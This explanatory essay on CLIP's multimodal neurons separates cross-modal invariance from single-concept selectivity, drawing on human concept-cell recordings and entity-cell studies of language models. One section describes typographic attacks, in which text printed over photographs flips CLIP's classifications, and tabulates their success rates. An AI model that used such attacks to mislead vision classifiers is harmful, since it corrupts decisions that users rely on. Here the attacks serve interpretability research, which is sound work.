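# Cross-modal invariance and single-concept selectivity in CLIP's multimodal neurons

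## What a multimodal neuron is, and the two properties that get confused

A multimodal neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to one subject across very different kinds of picture, such as a photograph, a drawing or an image of its written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed the term from neuroscience for units they had found in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. The best-known example is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which, according to OpenAI, responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero, in costume or illustrated.

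People conclude from a list like that that the neuron keeps responding to its subject when the style of the picture changes, and that it stands for that subject alone. These two claims need separate evidence. The Spider-Man neuron is some evidence against the second, because it also responds to pictures of ordinary spiders.

### CLIP's two encoders and what "cross-modal" can mean

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), consists of two networks. An image encoder turns the pixels of a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Neither encoder receives the other's input. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Radford, Kim and colleagues tried two designs for the image encoder: ResNets, which are convolutional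 networks that slide small filters across the picture, and Vision Transformers, which cut the picture into patches and process them as a sequence. They trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet.

The training task is matching. Each step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes a score for every combination of an image with a caption, N × N in all. The score s(i, j) is the cosine similarity of image i's vector and caption j's vector, meaning their dot product after scaling both to length one, multiplied by a factor that the model learns. Only the N scores with i = j belong to real pairs. For the images, the loss is

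L(images) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small when each image scores much higher with its own caption than with the other N − 1. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single step compares more than a billion combinations.

This loss depends only on the network's output vectors. A network could produce excellent vectors with every concept spread across thousands of neurons, so we have to examine the neurons themselves to find out whether single neurons correspond to single concepts.

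The phrase "responding to text" can mislead here. Goh and colleagues worked almost entirely on the image encoder. When they report that a neuron responds to the word "spider", they mean that its activation rose when the encoder was given a picture of the written word, with no caption. CLIP had learned to recognise written words as visual patterns and to connect them with their meanings, at least for words in the Latin alphabet.

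"Cross-modal" has a second sense, which is agreement between the two encoders: a photograph of a spider and the caption "a spider" get similar vectors. Goh and colleagues count this as another kind of multimodality but find it less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce it. This agreement is a property of whole vectors, not of individual neurons. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. Good agreement between picture and caption is therefore not evidence that any one unit carries the concept. Nor does a unit that fires on both spiders and the printed word "spider" provide evidence about the text encoder, since it reads both as images. Below, "cross-modal invariance" means the behaviour of a single image-side neuron across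 forms, which are the ways a picture can present an idea (photograph, drawing, symbol, written word).

Later work uses the term in another sense. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA, a model that passes the output of a CLIP image encoder into a language model. The language model processes image and text tokens in the same layers, so a single neuron can receive both, which no neuron in CLIP can. They label a neuron "multi-modal" when the samples that activate it most contain several highly active image tokens and several highly active text tokens. One such neuron responds to doughnuts in a photograph and to the tokens of the word in its description. The rule only counts active tokens and does not require the image and text to concern the same thing, though they observe that the two usually match.

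### Activations, and what counts as firing

Most of the neurons in the 2021 work come from the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. That layer has about 2,560 neurons, each of which applies one learned filter at every position in the picture. This produces a small grid of values, whose average or maximum is a single number for the picture, the neuron's activation.

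A neuron's raw activation has no natural unit, because doubling all the weights into the neuron and halving all the weights out of it doubles the activation without changing the model's outputs. Goh and colleagues therefore divide the activation by its standard deviation over a large set of images, and report how many standard deviations a picture moves the neuron from zero. Zero is a sensible origin because the next operation in the network, a rectifier, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Goh and colleagues measure the activation before the rectifier, so some pictures produce values well below zero.

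The tails of CLIP neurons' activation distributions fall off roughly exponentially, much more slowly than those of a normal distribution. A normal distribution would produce a value 10 standard deviations from the mean less than once in 10²² draws, but Goh and colleagues plot activations beyond 30 standard deviations. Weak activations still vastly outnumber strong ones.

A neuron's activation is a matter of degree, so saying that it "fires" requires a threshold. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) chose a separate threshold for each unit, aiming for it to fire on 1% of random inputs. Other thresholds are possible, and the choice matters a good deal, as shown below.

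### Invariance and selectivity

With a threshold fixed, both properties become conditional probabilities. Let c be a concept and m a form in which pictures can present it.

- **Invariance:** P(fires | c, m) is high for every form m.
- **Selectivity:** P(c | fires) is high.

The definition of invariance uses the word "every" because an average over all pictures of a concept can hide a failure. If nine in ten of those pictures are photographs, a neuron that doesn't respond to drawings or written names could still fire on 90% of them.

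The two probabilities run in opposite directions. Invariance starts from pictures of the concept and asks how often the neuron fires, while selectivity starts from the firings and asks how often the concept is there. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(c | fires) = P(fires | c) P(c) / [ P(fires | c) P(c) + P(fires | not c) P(not c) ]

Invariance pushes P(fires | c) towards one but does not constrain P(fires | not c), the rate of firing on everything else, on which selectivity mostly depends. For example, a neuron that fires on every picture is perfectly invariant for every concept but selective for none. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on colour photographs of umbrellas is perfectly selective for umbrellas, but it is not invariant because it does not fire on pencil sketches of them.

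Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Goodfellow and colleagues write that an invariant feature should "respond only to one stimulus" despite changes in position, lighting and so on, which builds selectivity into the word "invariant". Anyone who demonstrates invariance in this sense seems to have demonstrated selectivity too. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues are more careful about human neurons that respond to one celebrity's picture and name, remarking that a larger set of test images might well reveal other things that activate these neurons. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) list the two properties separately when they describe an idealised concept cell, where selectivity means reacting to a single concept and invariance means reacting to various representations of it. They add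 that nobody can test a cell on all concepts.

Invariance is easier to test than selectivity. A researcher can check invariance with a short list of forms and a few dozen pictures of each. Selectivity is a claim about everything else, so any real test can cover only a sample of the alternatives. *Color in Visual-Language Models (2025)* classes a CLIP neuron as "Color Multimodal" when the neuron is selective for one colour as a written word, as the colour of the lettering and as the colour of the background. This tests both properties and is stricter than most tests, but it establishes selectivity only against other colours. Goh and colleagues describe a yellow neuron that also fires for images of the words "banana" and "lemon", which a comparison among colours alone would have missed.

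The two properties may tend to occur together in living brains. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* found that in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, neurons with sharper preferences among shapes also kept those preferences better when size, position or orientation changed. This correlation would help anyone trying to infer selectivity from invariance, but it concerns changes far milder than the step from a photograph to a printed word, and it would need to be established separately for CLIP.

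### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 images depicts an umbrella, counting photographs, drawings and the written word. A neuron fires on 95% of umbrella images in each of these forms and on 0.2% of all other images.

If we run a million images through the model and a thousand of them contain an umbrella, the neuron fires on 950 of those. It also fires on 0.2% of the remaining 999,000, which is 1,998 images. Umbrellas therefore account for 950 of 2,948 firings, or about 32%, because images without umbrellas are 999 times as common.

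If the 95% stays fixed, changing only the rate of stray firing can move selectivity across nearly its whole range. With no stray firings, selectivity is 100%. If the neuron also fires on all the other images, selectivity drops to about 0.1%. To reach 90%, it can fire on at most about 1 in 9,500 of them. The mix of test images matters just as much. On 500 umbrella images and 500 others, the same neuron would fire about 475 times on umbrellas and once on anything else, and would look 99.8% selective.

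In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found this effect in AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier. They recorded its units' responses to 721,536 photographs and scored each unit by informedness, which is the share of a category's images that activate the unit minus the share of all other images that do. (The umbrella neuron would score 0.948.) The best unit scored 0.91, for Monarch butterflies, but they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold showed something other than a Monarch. That figure looks slightly too high, since with 1,241 Monarchs in the set, an informedness of 0.91 allows at most about 98%. Even at 98%, though, the unit would not be a butterfly detector.

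Raising the threshold improves selectivity but reduces invariance. For another Monarch-preferring unit in AlexNet, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly were Monarchs, but those 59 were less than 5% of all the Monarchs in the set. In CLIP, a higher threshold could exclude written names while still including photographs. So a claim that a neuron has both properties has to mean that it has both at the same threshold, because measuring selectivity on the strongest activations and invariance on moderate ones describes two different detectors.

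A neuron that fires rarely isn't necessarily selective for a single concept, either. Goodfellow and colleagues score a unit's invariance by dividing its firing rate on altered versions of its best inputs by its firing rate on random inputs. They divide by the second rate to make sure that the unit is selective and "not simply always active". This rules out a neuron that fires on everything. But suppose a unit fires on 1% of inputs, their target rate, and a concept appears in 0.1% of them. Even if the unit fires every time the concept appears, only a tenth of its firings are on that concept, and it could still get the maximum score of 100.

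### What the other firings are

The 32% figure measures how common the stray firings are, but not what caused them. The 1,998 images could be of several kinds, and the right description of the neuron depends on which kinds they are.

The non-umbrella images might nearly all show banjos. Then the neuron responds to two unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Alternatively, the images might show raincoats, puddles, grey streets and the printed word "drizzle". These are related, so someone could reasonably say that the neuron responds to one concept, wet weather, and that "umbrella" was too narrow a label. Or the images might be a few pictures that have nothing in common and barely passed the threshold. In that case the neuron is a noisy umbrella detector. It fails the test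 of selectivity, but it isn't polysemantic, because it has no second meaning.

The wet-weather case depends on how broadly the concept is defined. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how this breadth affects both probabilities, using a test set of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires on the first three. Under the label "dog", the neuron fires on every dog, but only two of its three firings are on dogs. Under the label "animal", every firing is on an animal, but the neuron fires on only half of the animals. Only the label "pet" scores perfectly on both measures. A label that is too narrow passes the test of responding but fails the test of selectivity, and a label that is too broad does the reverse. Someone who reports only one of the two numbers can therefore always choose a label that scores well.

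(The names of these numbers vary. Gale and colleagues treat the neuron as the detector, so that precision is the share of firings on the concept and recall is the share of the concept's appearances that cause firing. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron, which swaps the two words.)

The combinations look like this, with an invented neuron in each cell and "umbrella" as the concept throughout.

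| | Selective | Not selective |
|---|---|---|
| **Invariant** | Fires on umbrellas in photographs, drawings and writing, and on almost nothing else | Fires on umbrellas in photographs, drawings and writing, and just as readily on banjos in all three |
| **Not invariant** | Fires on photographs of open umbrellas and on almost nothing else; silent for sketches and for the word | Fires on dark curved edges: some photographs of umbrellas, some domes, some car roofs; silent for the word |

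Showing a neuron photographs, drawings and written names of umbrellas can reveal whether it responds to umbrellas in all three forms, but not whether it responds only to umbrellas, because the test includes no other concepts, such as banjos.

### Facets, and three ways to read them

Before CLIP existed, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called the distinct kinds of image that activate a neuron its facets. Their standard example is the output neuron for "grocery store" in an image classifier, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A common way to find out what a neuron detects is to start from random pixels and adjust them until the activation is as high as possible, but for a neuron like this one the result mixes incompatible fragments. Nguyen and colleagues instead sorted about 1,300 training images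 of a class into ten clusters, using the network's internal representation of each image. They then averaged 15 images near the centre of each cluster and started the adjustment from that average. This produced ten separate pictures, including a storefront, rows of fruit and a scene with a cashier. For the bell-pepper neuron, the pictures included red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers still on the plant.

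A neuron's facets are the groups found by sorting whatever activates it, with no concept assumed, whereas forms are ways of presenting a concept already named. The facets of an umbrella neuron may include every form of an umbrella, and also a banjo. Goh and colleagues call CLIP's neurons extreme examples of multi-faceted neurons, and they use the word "polysemantic" for those whose facets are unrelated. Selectivity depends on what, if anything, the facets have in common, so finding many facets doesn't show whether a neuron is selective.

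There are three main explanations for the facets of a neuron in CLIP. They may all be presentations of a single concept, much as some neuroscientists have described certain cells in the human brain. The neuron may instead respond to a theme, most strongly to a central person or thing and less strongly to things associated with it. Or unrelated concepts may share the neuron, perhaps because the network has more features to store than neurons to store them in. For example, the Spider-Man neuron also fires for a photograph of an ordinary spider. Under the single-concept explanation, that response is an imperfection or a sign that the neuron is mislabelled. Under the thematic explanation, it is expected. Under the third, the response may belong to a second concept that happens to share part of its name with Spider-Man.

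## The view that a shared response to picture and word marks a single concept

A photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" share no outline, colour or texture. A neuron that detected any of these features would respond to only one of the two images, so if a neuron responds strongly to both, it is most likely responding to their meaning. On this view, that meaning is the right label for the neuron, and a response to both picture and word shows that the neuron represents a single concept.

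### The argument from common meaning

Neither coincidence nor a visual detail shared by the images explains the match between picture and word well.

A rough calculation rules out coincidence as the reason a neuron responds to matching words and pictures. Goh and colleagues turned English words into images and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron. Suppose the list holds 10,000 words and a neuron's response to words is unrelated to its response to photographs. The chance that its top word names the thing in the photographs is then 1 in 10,000, so we would expect about 0.26 matches in a layer of 2,560 neurons. If we accepted any of a hundred related words, we would expect about 26. But the agreement usually goes well beyond one word. In RN50x4, 64 neurons have geographical words as all five of their top words. Even if a tenth of the list were geographical, this would happen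 by chance in only one neuron in 100,000. Many of these neurons also fire for the matching part of a world map, even when the map has no labels.

Shared visual detail is a more plausible explanation for responses to words, because some CLIP neurons do track spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing". But it can't explain a neuron that Goh and colleagues associate with positivity, which responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The neuron also responds to congratulations in several languages, so the shared meaning is broad. Shared visual detail also fits CLIP's response to Arabic or Chinese writing, which activates the neuron for the relevant region of the world but apparently none for the meanings of the words.

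Image networks don't normally respond to the same concept across photographs, drawings and text. Goh and colleagues compare CLIP with InceptionV1, an older classifier trained on labelled photographs without captions. InceptionV1's detector for people responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Much of the appeal of this view comes from recordings in people. Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for days or weeks while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is central to memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure. In a half-hour screening session, the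 patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time. When a picture makes a neuron fire, the researchers later show the patient different pictures of the same person or thing.

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the most famous neuron from this work, which responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other things, including other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Another neuron responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry, even in her Catwoman mask, and to her written name but not to other names. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, collects such cases to argue that the brain makes wide use of "grandmother cells", a half-joking term for neurons that each stand for one complex thing,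 such as your grandmother. One of his examples is a hippocampal neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana as well as to a picture of one and the written word.

The human recordings also supply a converse test, in which the picture stays the same but its meaning to the patient changes. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, describe an experiment with ambiguous blends of two familiar faces, such as Bob Marley's and Whoopi Goldberg's. A neuron that fired to Goldberg and not to Marley responded strongly to the blend when the patient recognised Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised Marley. According to Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014),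 in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, when pictures were shown very briefly, concept cells fired only if the patient recognised the picture, although the picture and its duration were identical each time. These neurons therefore seem to track what the picture means to the patient.

The selectivity of these cells is less impressive. The Oprah Winfrey cell also responded to Whoopi Goldberg, though more weakly. The Aniston cell, the standard example of a single-concept cell, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and Kubska and Kamiński add that it did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, her husband at one time. Rey and colleagues write that it is not uncommon for a cell to respond to two concepts, and they list one cell for Luke Skywalker and Yoda and another for the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In the odour recordings, one neuron responded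 to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, but also to the smell of anise.

A defender of the single-concept reading can sometimes explain an unexpected response by redefining the concept. Kubska and Kamiński suggest that the Aniston cell probably responded to *Friends*. They also describe a cell that fired to both the Sydney Opera House and the Bahá'í temple in India, in a patient who confirmed that he did not distinguish between the two buildings. He had one concept for both, so the cell was as selective as his knowledge allowed. This defence is good because the patient's report is independent evidence for it. Without such evidence, a defender could redefine the concept after each unexpected response, and no result could count against the claim.

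There is also an estimate of how many things one of these neurons responds to. From the number of neurons recorded in a session, the number of pictures and the number of neurons that responded, researchers calculated that each neuron in the medial temporal lobe helps to encode between 50 and 150 distinct people or objects. Rey and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, for three reasons:

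- The pictures showed things that mattered to the patient, which makes responses more likely.
- A set of about 100 pictures cannot reveal a response rate below 1%.
- Researchers easily miss the most selective neurons, because the few things that would trigger them are probably not in the set.

But they accept that a neuron that responded to only one concept might have responded to others if the patients had seen more pictures.

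A neuron that responds to 100 concepts would often look like a neuron that responds to one. Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 people and things and that a neuron responds to a random 100 of them. In a screening set of 100 pictures, the neuron will respond to one on average. Of the neurons like this that respond to any picture in the set, about 58% will respond to exactly one. Real associations are not random, as the example of Aniston and Kudrow shows, but the calculation suggests that a single response among 100 pictures is weak evidence that a neuron responds to only one concept.

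### How neuroscientists test the two properties apart

In his account of the grandmother cell, which Roy quotes, Horace Barlow named invariance and selectivity as separate parts of the idea. Recent experiments test each separately.

The clearest numbers come from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They screened 17 patients with 100 to 150 pictures each, chose up to 12 pictures that made neurons fire, and built a short illustrated story from them. They then followed 1,415 units overnight. Some units were single neurons, and others were small groups whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one. Only 86 of those, or 27%, also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. Niediek and colleagues reserve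 the term "concept cell" for these 86 units.

So 228 units were selective but did not pass the test of invariance from picture to name. The share of selective units that also passed this test was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, which responds to places and scenes. If selectivity and invariance were two signs of one underlying property, we would expect these percentages to be much higher.

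The study doesn't measure how often a neuron that responds to both picture and name is selective, although people infer selectivity from such responses in CLIP. Measuring this would require the name responses of the 25 units that responded to several pictures, and Niediek and colleagues removed those units before counting. "Exactly one picture" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because the count appears to come from the evening and next-morning sessions, which used only the dozen or fewer pictures already chosen. In the invented example above, where each neuron has 100 concepts, about 95% of the neurons that responded to any of 12 pictures would respond to exactly one. The observed share was 314 of 339, or 93%. The comparison is loose, because the researchers chose pictures that had already produced responses, but it shows that a figure like 93% is compatible with neurons that have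 many concepts.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, also used two criteria, with only four pictures per session. They found 128 units that responded to one of the four pictures, and 61 of these also responded more strongly to written questions that named the pictured thing. But 33 of the 61 fired to other pictures when the task required a comparison. For example, a neuron whose preferred picture was a tie also fired to a strawberry when the patient had just seen the tie and had to say which was bigger, but not when the patient only counted red crosses between the pictures. These extra responses came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred picture, which suggests that the patient was thinking of the tie while looking at the strawberry.

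With this result, proponents of the single-concept reading have another way to explain unexpected responses in people. Some patients who see Lisa Kudrow may think of Jennifer Aniston. This explanation does not apply to CLIP, whose image encoder processes each picture in a single pass, with no instructions and no memory of the previous picture. If a CLIP neuron fires to a strawberry, something in the image must have activated it.

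### Written words that change CLIP's answers

A neuron could respond to a written word without affecting the model's output. Goh and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which they added misleading text to a picture and checked whether CLIP's classification changed, which it often did. With the word "pizza" printed eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the model assigned a probability of 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "Chihuahua".

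To measure how often such attacks succeed, they printed the text in one font at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the model's top answer, and excluded images that the model had already put in that class. Before any attack, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

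| Text added | Target class | Average share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues found the "shark" attack by searching through ImageNet class names, and the other three by looking for CLIP neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. This is good evidence for part of the single-concept view, because the behaviour of individual neurons led them to mistakes that the whole model made. Words and pictures affect the same decisions, and text can outweigh everything else in the photograph.

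The attacks are less informative about single neurons because printing a word on a picture changes many neurons' activations at once. Goh and colleagues tested some emotion neurons more directly. They artificially raised one neuron's activation while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word went up.

If anything, the typographic attacks are evidence against the view that these neurons are selective for a single concept. The neuron used in the "trash" attack responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces. The attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time because it depends only on what happens when the word is present.

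The "$$$" attack works because the neuron involved is not selective for a single concept. It responds to piggy banks, but also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and OpenAI calls it a finance neuron. A neuron that responded only to piggy banks, in pictures and in writing, would not respond to a row of dollar signs. The model uses a sign of money in general as evidence for a piggy bank.

### Entity cells in language models

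The strongest causal evidence for the single-concept view comes from recent work on language models. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one named person, place or thing and give the model access to stored facts about it. These models process only text, so the evidence concerns different names for the same entity, such as aliases, misspellings and translations.

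Their method begins with prompts that mention one entity in different connections, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron they record the activation at the last token of the name (a token is a word or piece of a word). They convert this activation to a standard score z by subtracting the neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over the same prompts. The neuron's stability score for the entity is

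S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the prompts about the entity, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores well if its activation is far from its usual level and nearly the same in every prompt. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the candidates for 99% of 200 popular entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

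Yona and colleagues then tested whether the candidate cells affect recall. In the suppression test, they multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. Multiplying the Barack Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed, meaning that suppressing them substantially reduced recall specifically about the entity without disrupting the model in general.

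Yona and colleagues also ran the reverse test on those 131 cells. They replaced the entity's name in a question with the letter X ("Who is the spouse of X?"), set the model's internal state at X to an average over entities, and then switched on one cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The model succeeded on 63.3% of the questions with the entity's own cell switched on, and on 1.8% with either a different entity's cell or no cell switched on. The 63.3% is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity from a range of settings.

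The neurons also show a kind of invariance. Most alternative spellings and phrasings of Obama's name led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages and scripts. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

The results are weaker in models other than Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 5 of the 40 neurons that passed the suppression test also passed the test of switching the neuron on. The figures were 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B and 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B. In these four models, different forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Suppressing a neuron in OLMo-7B also damaged recall about the control entity. Results were less clear even in the newer Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B, so single-neuron access to an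 entity may be peculiar to some models.

The stability score doesn't measure whether a neuron belongs exclusively to one entity, since it uses only prompts about the entity in question. The generic prompts provide a baseline, but Yona and colleagues deliberately made them unspecific to any entity, and they recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, wherever that fell. A neuron that fired equally for every proper name could therefore get a high score for Obama, Trump and Paris. The full list of neurons makes such an extreme case unlikely, because nearly every entity has a different top neuron. But the top neuron for one entity may still fire for others.

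The score has another weakness when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues say they used two per entity. Two values can easily be close by accident, and a neuron with z values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores above 1,000, whereas one with values of 10 and 12, a far stronger response, scores roughly 100.

The control entities add some evidence of specificity, but more for a cell's effects than for its inputs. If recall about Trump survives when the Obama cell is suppressed, the model doesn't need that cell to recall facts about Trump. The cell might still fire when Trump's name appears, if other neurons can supply the facts. Switching on the wrong cell shows that different cells push the model towards different answers, but not which names activate each cell in ordinary text.

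The list contains some counterexamples. Madrid shares a top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share one, which is reasonable for a neuron about Japan. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so a neuron can pass a test of "entity-specific" loss for two different entities. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activation at that word, so the neuron may be responding partly to the word itself.

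### Where the inference stops

Common meaning remains the best explanation of why a neuron responds alike to the forms of one concept, but, as with the invented neuron for umbrellas and banjos, that agreement cannot rule out a second concept. For the waste-container neuron, let D stand for its responses to photographs of waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". We should expect D equally whether the neuron responds to waste alone or to waste and necklaces:

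P(D | waste only) / P(D | waste and necklaces) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, evidence with a likelihood ratio of one does not change the odds between two hypotheses. Adding drawings of waste containers, or the word in other languages, would make coincidence an even less likely explanation of D, but the ratio would still be one. Someone could prefer the first hypothesis because it is simpler, but that preference cannot be based on D, and the estimate of up to 150 items for a human neuron is a reason to hold it only tentatively.

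Tests with other names and faces change the ratio only for the alternatives they include. The Aniston cell did not respond to 80 other pictures, yet it still fired to Lisa Kudrow.

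## The view that the neurons track a theme: the person neurons

The Jennifer Aniston cell's response to Lisa Kudrow needs a special explanation if the cell represents one person, but not if it represents a theme that includes Aniston and the people around her. Goh and colleagues prefer the thematic explanation for the neurons in CLIP, which they generally think of as "something like the visual version of a topic feature". They warn that the name "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for human cells, might lead people to overinterpret the artificial ones. OpenAI described even the human cells as responding to clusters of concepts around "a common high-level theme".

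### What a topic feature is

A topic feature is a number inside a language model that rises when a text concerns a certain subject, whatever words it uses. A baseball feature, for example, would rise for "pitcher", "inning" and "Yankees". A word embedding assigns a vector to each word, and words like these get similar vectors because they tend to occur in the same passages. On the thematic view, a CLIP neuron responds to things that would be close together in such an embedding, and most strongly to whatever is at the centre of the group.

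CLIP's training may explain why the image encoder learns such features. The two encoders have to produce matching vectors, and language models generally learn topic features, so either the text encoder has to lose its topic features or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. Chris Olah, a researcher on the 2021 study, discussed CLIP's region neurons in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He thinks these neurons exist because the setting of an image changes what people say about it, and he doubts that they exist because they match particular words, such as "Canada". People in Canada, for example, are more likely to mention maple syrup. Similarly, a photograph of a Trump rally makes a caption about the border wall or the vice-president more likely. A neuron that responds to all of these subjects could help match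 more captions than one that responds only to Trump.

Some evidence for this comes from the way CLIP handles written words. Goh and colleagues gave the image encoder pictures of words, recorded the whole layer's activations for each one, and subtracted the average over all the words. They then compared each word's nearest neighbours with those from a text-only model by Ronan Collobert and colleagues. For "France", the text-only model gives other countries, such as Austria, Belgium and Germany. CLIP gives "French", "Paris" and "Notre", along with "Francis" and "Pairs", presumably because of their spelling. For "Jesus", the text-only list includes "Vishnu" and "Satan", whereas CLIP's includes "Bible" and "Gospel". The text-only neighbours are mostly things of the same kind, while CLIP's are mostly things people mention together. We would expect this pattern if many of the neurons tracked themes,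 though individual neurons could still behave differently from the layer as a whole.

A simple geometric model shows what the thematic view predicts for one neuron. Suppose that the content of each image has a vector x, that the neuron has a preferred direction w, and that

activation = k cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and w, and k is the neuron's largest possible response. If Trump's vector lies along w, an image of him produces k. An image of someone whose vector has a cosine of 0.3 with w produces 30% of that, and an unrelated image produces roughly zero. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the activation is negative. A neuron like this has no sharp boundary between its subject and everything else.

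In the interview with Wiblin, Olah said that he felt "really nervous" about describing these neurons as being about concepts, although he found the description tempting and thought that a lot of it would be true. He mentioned a Barack Obama neuron that also fires a little for American flags and for Michelle Obama. He was less hesitant in 2024, when he described the Trump neuron as "abstracting over this general concept" in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. But he mentioned only its responses to Trump's face and name there and cited no new measurements, so this seems to be a change of emphasis.

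### The Donald Trump neuron

Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Whether a person gets their own neuron seems to depend partly on chance, but the researchers think it also depends on how often the person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

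The neuron responds strongly to Trump in many settings and to effigies and caricatures of him. It also responds to his political symbols and messages, such as "The Wall" and "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and it represents them with combinations of neurons. Goh and colleagues say that the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence helps to represent Pence. If so, the response isn't the mistake it would be in a pure Trump detector. We could test this by switching off the Trump neuron and checking whether CLIP gets worse at recognising Pence.

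To find out what activates the neuron, Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images from across its range of activation. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This is strong evidence of selectivity, but "related to Trump" covers hats and slogans as well as the man, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the images showed his face and how many showed campaign merchandise.

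The figure also applies only to a small part of the neuron's activity. Suppose 1 in 1,000 images activates the neuron above 5 standard deviations, and 1 in 100,000 activates it above 30. Then the images above 30 are only 1% of those above 5. If 90% of that 1% are related to Trump, the share for all the images above 5 could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%, depending on the images in between. These frequencies are invented, but extreme activations are rare enough that Goh and colleagues had to check millions of images to find enough examples.

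Nothing in CLIP applies a threshold of 30 to this neuron. An activation of 10 still gets through the rectifier, at a third of the strength of an activation of 30. This weakens any defense of the single-concept view that ignores the weaker responses and calls the neuron a Trump detector with a threshold of 30. The 90% figure also doesn't show how many drawings of Trump or images of his name exceed that threshold.

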